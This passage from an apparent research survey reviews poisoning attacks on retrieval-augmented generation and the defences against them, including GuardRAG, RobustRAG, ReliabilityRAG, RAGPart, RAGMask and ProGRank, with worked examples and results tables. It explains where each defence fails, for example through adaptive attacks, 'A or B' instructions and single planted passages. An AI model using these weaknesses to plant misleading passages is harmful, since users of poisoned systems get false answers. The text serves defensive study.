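Kumar and Sahaym propose judging a test, before running any detector, by how many planted passages contain the exact question and how many have a length typical of the collection. They argue that these measures predict which collections will make detectors look nearly perfect. This is the audit's most ambitious claim, but it has the weakest support. For individual combinations of collection, attack and defence, the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases, little better than chance. They make the claim only for whole collections, and four collections are too few to test it.

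The experiment that deleted the question doesn't depend on this prediction. It used PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else, so it is the most convincing part of the audit.

### The 2025 benchmark and GuardRAG

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by Baolei Zhang and colleagues, is a broader comparison that tested 13 attacks against seven defences. Kumar and Sahaym cite its finding that detectors examining passages' content had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks. This failure is more striking because the benchmark's passages contained the exact question, which should have made them easier to detect. Unlike most evaluations in the audit, the benchmark reported false-positive rates, but it didn't test what happened when the question was removed.

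Jiao and colleagues' GuardRAG, from October 2026, achieved much better results by examining groups of passages. It retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates and measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour. It then sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between neighbouring values and uses the midpoint of that gap as the distance limit for grouping passages.

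In one example, the question is what title a football federation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The five planted passages had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.319 and 0.362, and the next smallest distance was 0.611. GuardRAG therefore set its limit at 0.486, which put the planted passages in one group and left the other five passages separate.

GuardRAG gives each group of at least three passages a suspicion score:

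$$S = \cos(q, \mu)\,\log(n+1)\,\frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here q is the question's vector, μ is the group's average vector, n is the number of passages in the group, and σ is their average distance from μ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A large, compact group close to the question gets a high score, and GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score.

Jiao and colleagues tested six language models with five planted passages per question. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack succeeded on an average of 4.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 0.8% from Natural Questions and 8.0% from MS MARCO. GuardRAG removed at least 95% of the planted passages on each dataset. These results depend on the attacker planting several similar passages, but probably not on the giveaway of a passage beginning with the question, since the planted passages in the paper's examples don't begin that way.

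Two adaptive attacks tested this dependence. The first split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different meanings. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. It removes only one cluster, so the passages must usually have stayed close enough to form a single cluster, which makes this a weak test. In the second, an attacker who could see GuardRAG's decisions chose the five best of 15 candidate passages. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without the defence.

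GuardRAG has no minimum suspicion score. Whenever it finds a group of three or more, it removes one, even if nobody has attacked the system. On clean results, it removed 11.4% of genuine passages. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. The paraphrases resemble the text of several websites reporting the same fact.

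Accuracy can also hide the loss of evidence. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, GuardRAG put five planted passages and four genuine ones in the same group and removed all nine, leaving only an advertisement for rental flats. The language model still named the right county, presumably because it had learned the answer in training. It would have had no learned answer to use if the question had been about a private document or a recent event.

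Jiao and colleagues didn't compare GuardRAG with TrustRAG or RAGDefender, the other filters that look for similar passages, so it's unclear whether GuardRAG's grouping method is an improvement. Its minimum group size is also a weakness against CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted passage per question. GuardRAG can't remove that passage without grouping it with at least two others, which would probably be genuine.

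## Limiting what a planted passage can do

A filter can't remove a planted passage it doesn't recognise, so other defences limit how much each planted passage can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One planted passage can then spoil only one of the answers being combined.

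### A vote among passages

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question. Seven support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and two don't help. The model answers from each passage alone, and the right answer wins by seven votes to one. If each planted passage replaces one that supported the right answer and adds a vote for the wrong one, two planted passages narrow the vote to five to three, three produce a tie at four to four, and four make the wrong answer win by five to three.

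This limit doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain. If an attacker plants k′ passages, the right answer is safe when its lead among the remaining genuine passages exceeds k′. With two planted passages, the genuine votes are five to one, so the lead of four is large enough. With three, the genuine votes are four to one, and the right answer is no longer guaranteed because its lead only equals the number of planted passages.

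Votes are harder to count when the model writes free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those with a count of at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and α and β are fixed settings. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing any passage.

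The second solution combines the answers one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, because no probability exceeds 1. If "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 4.9 among the genuine passages, two planted passages can't change the choice. When the lead is too small, the system can fall back on the token the model would choose without any passages.

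### What the guarantee covers

An answer is certified if it stays correct whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of questions with certified answers. Xiang and colleagues measured it with one planted passage among ten, using passages from Google Search. They tested 100 questions from each dataset, including RealtimeQA, which contains questions about the news, and used 50 people for the biographies.

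The table shows results for the vote on multiple-choice questions and for the keyword method on the other tasks. The ordinary figures come from tests without an attack. The biography figures are scores out of 100 from a language-model judge.

| Task | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, RobustRAG | Llama 2, certified | GPT-3.5, no defence | GPT-3.5, RobustRAG | GPT-3.5, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
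| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Natural Questions | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

Certified accuracy on short answers is low partly because few passages contain the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26% of the Google results for RealtimeQA questions and 31% of those for Natural Questions contained the answer word for word. If only two of ten passages support the right answer, one planted passage can produce a tie.

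Certified accuracy is also a worst-case figure, and real attacks did less damage. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA short answers was 64% with the keyword method and 1% without it. The attacker's answer still appeared in 12% of the defended system's replies.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of planted passages grows. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three planted passages out of ten but was zero with five. PoisonedRAG plants five per question, and the retriever returns nearly all of them, so RobustRAG can't guarantee anything against that attack unless another defence first keeps some of them out. The guarantee is also weaker if the attacker can rewrite a passage the system already retrieves, since this can remove the best evidence instead of the lowest-ranked passage.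 Allowing such rewrites lowered certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71% to 59% with the Mistral model.

The default keyword settings protect against at most one planted passage. With α = 0.2 and ten passages, the threshold never exceeds 2, so an attacker with two planted passages can get any word into the final prompt. Higher thresholds prevent this but remove more genuine words.

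The printed procedure for certifying keyword answers also seems to have a gap. When four or fewer genuine passages produce an answer, the threshold is so low that a word from a single planted passage can meet it. The procedure considers only words from the genuine answers, so it could certify a question that isn't safe. If the researchers' code does the same, some of the keyword figures are too high. The token-by-token method doesn't have this problem, and its certified accuracy on RealtimeQA short answers was similar, at 31% with Llama 2 and 37% with Mistral.

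The procedure measures how robust a system is on test questions. The system's owner can't use it to check a live answer, because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine.

### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives that person's birthplace. A model that reads them separately can't answer from either. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, so their results don't show how much accuracy RobustRAG loses on questions that need more than one. They suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and defending each separately.

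The system can also put neighbouring passages into small groups and answer from each group. With Mistral and the token-by-token method, groups of three removed a loss of seven percentage points on RealtimeQA short answers. But a planted passage can spoil the answer from its whole group, so certified accuracy falls. Grouping helps with the film question only if both passages are in the same group.

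Reading passages separately should help against InceptionRAG, which splits a false claim between two planted passages. The model can't combine the halves if it never reads them together. The defence blocks a correct answer about the director for the same reason.

RobustRAG may worsen answers that need to combine facts from many passages, as a good biography does. GPT-3.5's score on biographies fell by 17 points with RobustRAG. The keyword method keeps a phrase only if it appears in several answers, so it can drop a true fact that only one source mentions.

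Shen and colleagues reran RobustRAG's keyword method and found larger losses on short answers. With Mistral and ten passages, the method lowered accuracy from 64% to 56% on RealtimeQA and from 56.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. In the original tests by Xiang and colleagues, it had raised Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 71%. The two studies ranked the passages differently. They also scored answers differently, as Xiang and colleagues searched each reply for the correct answer, while Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. Shen and colleagues were also comparing RobustRAG with their own defence.

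### Trusting higher-ranked sources

ReliabilityRAG defends against planted passages by keeping only the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. To find contradictions, it compares the answers the model gives from each passage alone. The model then answers from the selected passages together, so it can still combine facts from different sources unless the filter has removed a passage it needs.

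When two sets of passages are equally large and neither contains a contradiction, ReliabilityRAG chooses the set whose passages rank higher in the search results. For example, it chooses the passages ranked first, second and third over those ranked first, second and fifth.

For a list of 50 passages, rank matters much more. The system draws 20 random pairs of passages and answers the question from each pair. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the first is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the fiftieth. The system then looks for contradictions among the 20 answers. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA when one of the 50 passages contained an instruction to give a wrong answer.

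| System | No attack | Planted passage first | Planted passage 25th | Planted passage 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 72% | 54% | 68% | 72% |

ReliabilityRAG had the highest accuracy in every column, but it was weakest when the planted passage ranked first. The attacker's answer then appeared in about 22% of replies, compared with about 1% when the passage ranked last. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer less often than ReliabilityRAG when the passage ranked first.

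Attackers who target embedding rankings aim for first place, and GASLITE's passages reached it every time when the attacker knew the query. Rank can therefore protect a system only if it reflects something the attacker's wording can't change, such as a website's links or reputation. Shen and colleagues make this argument about web search, but they reordered Google's results with a reranker before testing, and Tamber and Lin found that rerankers are easy to fool. Shen and colleagues also placed the planted passages at chosen ranks, so their test doesn't measure how often an attacker could reach each rank.

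Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a planted passage approaches zero as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the model that detects contradictions rarely makes mistakes. For shorter lists, they ran simulations in which this model missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between planted and genuine passages. The chance of selecting a planted passage stayed near zero as long as no more than about three in ten passages were planted.

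The proof and simulations assume that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when an attacker chooses the wording, because an answer that evades one comparison may evade them all. Shen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted passage tells the model to answer "A or B", which the detector rarely treats as contradicting A. When this passage ranked first, it entered the selected set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. But accuracy didn't fall (57.8% against 55.2%), because the model often chose A when it also read genuine passages.

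A better attack might use a passage that supports the right answer when the model reads it alone but the wrong answer when the model reads it with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case. RobustRAG's keyword method doesn't have this weakness when it reads passages one at a time, because the model never processes them together.

### Averaging fragments and masking words

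RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work with whatever list of passages the retriever returns. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) try to keep planted passages off that list by reducing how much each part of a passage affects its ranking.

RAGPart splits every passage into fragments, embeds each fragment separately and averages the vectors for different combinations of fragments. It runs the search on each set of averages and keeps the passages that appear most often in the results. The method relies on a fragment of an ordinary passage usually having a vector similar to that of the whole passage. When the dot product is used for scoring, the average vector's score is the average of the fragments' scores.

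Suppose the fragment of a planted passage that contains the trigger scores 0.9, and the other two fragments score 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the passage ranks below a genuine one whose fragments all score 0.6.

Five fragments can be grouped into ten combinations of three. If triggers affect two fragments, nine combinations contain at least one affected fragment, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one affected fragment isn't enough to win the ranking, so the planted passage wins only three of the ten searches and loses the majority vote. If triggers affect three fragments, seven combinations contain at least two affected fragments, and the guarantee fails.

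The assumption is weakest for retrievers that give long vectors higher scores. In the example above, a trigger fragment that scores 3.0 instead of 0.9 raises the average to 1.1, and the planted passage wins. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who tested Contriever among other retrievers, argue that such long vectors are hard to produce. But Li and colleagues' planted vectors on Contriever were about five times as long as genuine ones.

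RAGMask hides a few words at a time in each retrieved passage and measures how far the passage's similarity to the question falls. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes those words and then ranks the passages again. For example, if hiding a trigger lowers a passage's score from 0.80 to 0.45, the passage keeps the lower score. Genuine passages can also depend on a few words, such as the name in the question, so a low threshold would damage them too.

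Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, with four retrievers on questions from Natural Questions and FiQA, a set of financial questions. Their attackers made irrelevant documents rank highly by adding HotFlip triggers, scattering the trigger words through the document or copying the question into it. A fourth attack, AdvRAGgen, trained a language model to rewrite the document so that it ranked highly without repeating the question. The researchers report that both defences lowered every attack's retrieval success rate. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, and RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches.

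AdvRAGgen's texts had an average perplexity of 74 on Natural Questions and 53 on FiQA, compared with 143 for clean documents, so a filter for high perplexity would have missed them. But the language model learned to get its texts retrieved, not to evade RAGPart or RAGMask, so the experiment tested those defences against fluent text but not against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about RAGMask could try repeating the trigger so that masking one copy would barely change the score.

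Neither defence can stop a false passage that is about the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. Every part of it is relevant, so averaging or masking would not lower its rank. PoisonedRAG's false texts are also relevant, even without the copied question.

The defences also need extra computation, but at different times. RAGPart does most of this computation before any question arrives, but if it splits each passage into five fragments and combines them three at a time, it must search ten vectors per passage instead of one. RAGMask repeats its computation for every question. If it checks 20 passages of 100 tokens and hides ten tokens at a time, it needs 200 extra embeddings.

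### Reranking by instability

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, also look for scores that depend on a few words, but they leave the passage's text unchanged. Their method randomly drops some of the passage's tokens or some of the retriever's internal signals, and repeats this several times. Each time, it computes a gradient g_r, which describes how the similarity score would change if a small set of the retriever's weights changed. If the gradients point in different directions, the score is unstable. The measure of consistency over R runs is roughly

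$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert g_r \rVert^2}}$$

Two identical gradients of (1, 0) give a consistency of 1 and no penalty. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a consistency of 0.71 and a penalty of −log 0.71, or about 0.35. A second penalty depends on how far the least stable runs are from the average. ProGRank subtracts both penalties from the passage's similarity score and reranks the passages.

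A gate is meant to apply the penalties mainly to high-scoring passages, since only these can reach the top of the list. As printed, though, the formula hardly distinguishes between high and low scores. It applies the sigmoid function to a passage's cosine similarity minus a cut-off, so a passage 0.3 above the cut-off gets 57% of the penalty and one 0.3 below it still gets 43%.

ProGRank reduced the share of planted passages in the results, most strongly on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the hit rate for planted passages in the top 50 fell only to around 30%. Yin and colleagues report that the defence also remained effective against the adaptive attacks they tried, but they don't claim that every planted passage is unstable. The method targets passages whose rank depends on a few optimised words, and a fluent false passage about the question may be as stable as a genuine one.

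### Changing the retriever, or certifying its ranking

Adversarial training can make the retriever harder to fool by using attack passages as training examples of text that doesn't answer the question, so that the retriever learns to give them low scores. Li, Lupart and colleagues suggest using their nonsensical doubles of genuine documents in this way. They describe the approach as promising but didn't test it extensively.

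Generating doubles quickly matters because training the retriever requires many of them. At two minutes each, 100,000 doubles would take one graphics processor about 140 days. They also go out of date as training changes the retriever, because an attacker can search the finished model for new weaknesses.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary searches. Yu-An Liu and colleagues describe this trade-off in a 2024 study of rerankers, and they designed their training method to reduce it. A useful test of a retrained retriever would therefore measure both its accuracy on collections without planted passages and its resistance to a new attack designed using the retrained weights.

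In 2022, Chen Wu and colleagues proposed a certified ranking method, which guarantees a limit on how much an attacker can affect a document's ranking by replacing words with synonyms. The ranking model scores many versions of the document, each with randomly chosen synonyms, and the system uses the average score. Changing a few words has a limited effect on this average because many of the random versions stay the same.

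Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the allowed synonym swaps can affect at most 10% of a document's random versions. Its average score can then rise by at most 0.10. If the tenth-ranked document scores 0.70 and the attacker's scores 0.55, no allowed swaps can get the attacker's document into the top ten.

The guarantee covers only substitutions from the permitted list of synonyms. It doesn't apply when an attacker adds a trigger or a whole new passage, as most attacks on retrieval do. Ordinary accuracy can also fall, because the model scores documents after their words have been randomly changed. More substitutions make the score harder to manipulate but can remove the details that distinguish a good document from a merely related one. Scoring many versions of every document also takes more computation, so the method is more practical for a reranker's short list than for a collection of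 millions.

### Could a summariser use these methods?

ProGRank would be the easiest to adapt to extractive summarisation, because it needs only a score with a usable gradient. PreSumm computes such a score for every sentence, so a summariser could penalise sentences whose scores are unstable. RAGMask could also be adapted to hide words in each sentence and check whether the sentence's score falls. But a sentence has far fewer words than a passage, and hiding two or three may change a genuine sentence's score as much as a planted one's.

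RAGPart is harder to adapt because fragments of a sentence may mean little alone. A centroid summariser could instead average different groups of sentences and keep the sentences that rank highly most often. This might reduce the effect of a few off-topic copies, but it wouldn't stop a planted sentence that closely matches the article's overall subject.

RobustRAG's vote needs several sources that could each support the same claim, so it suits summaries of many documents better than summaries of one article. The nearest test of this is its biography-writing task, although the model writes the biographies in its own words instead of extracting sentences. ReliabilityRAG could use each source's reputation when summarising many documents. Within a single article, a sentence's position is a poor substitute for source rank, because an attacker who controls the opening would gain the most trust.

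RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG were tested on question answering and biographies, and RAGPart, RAGMask and ProGRank on retrieval for questions. These experiments can't show how well any of the five would protect sentence selection, or how many genuine sentences a summary would lose.
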